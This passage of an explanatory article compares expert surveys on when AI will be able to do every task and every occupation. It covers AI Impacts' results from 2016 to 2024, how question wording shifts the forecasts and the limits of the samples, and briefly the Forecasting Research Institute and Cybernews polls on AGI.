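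| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first column moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 18 years in the next two and a half years, when ChatGPT came out. Researchers evidently found progress in those years faster than they had expected. But of 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, researchers in the later surveys expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 group had.

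The dates in the columns are more than fifty years apart, which is a serious problem for anyone using these figures. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ. The questions about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles. Hanson pointed to a similar inconsistency in 2019 as a reason to distrust the earlier dates.

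Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, survey respondents who were asked for the year when its chance would reach 50 percent gave answers averaging 17 years away. When respondents were given years and asked for the chances, their answers implied 34 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends giving a range instead of a single year. Its own range, which combines answers about tasks and occupations, runs from a 20 percent chance by 2048 to an 80 percent chance by 2103.

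The sample also has limits. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found people to invite. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts hid the topic in its invitations and paid respondents so that it would not attract mainly people with strong opinions. The answers were more than eighteen months old when they came out in September 2026.

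The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel more recently, in April and May 2026. The resulting report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. The panel was therefore more cautious than AI Impacts' respondents, even though its definition leaves out physical work and its members had seen another year of progress.

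At the other extreme, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. By that looser standard, 22 percent said AGI already exists, and another 24 percent expected it within two years. Yet 52 percent thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental discovery, and only 19 percent were confident that current methods are enough. The sample is small, and the respondents may not be typical of the field.
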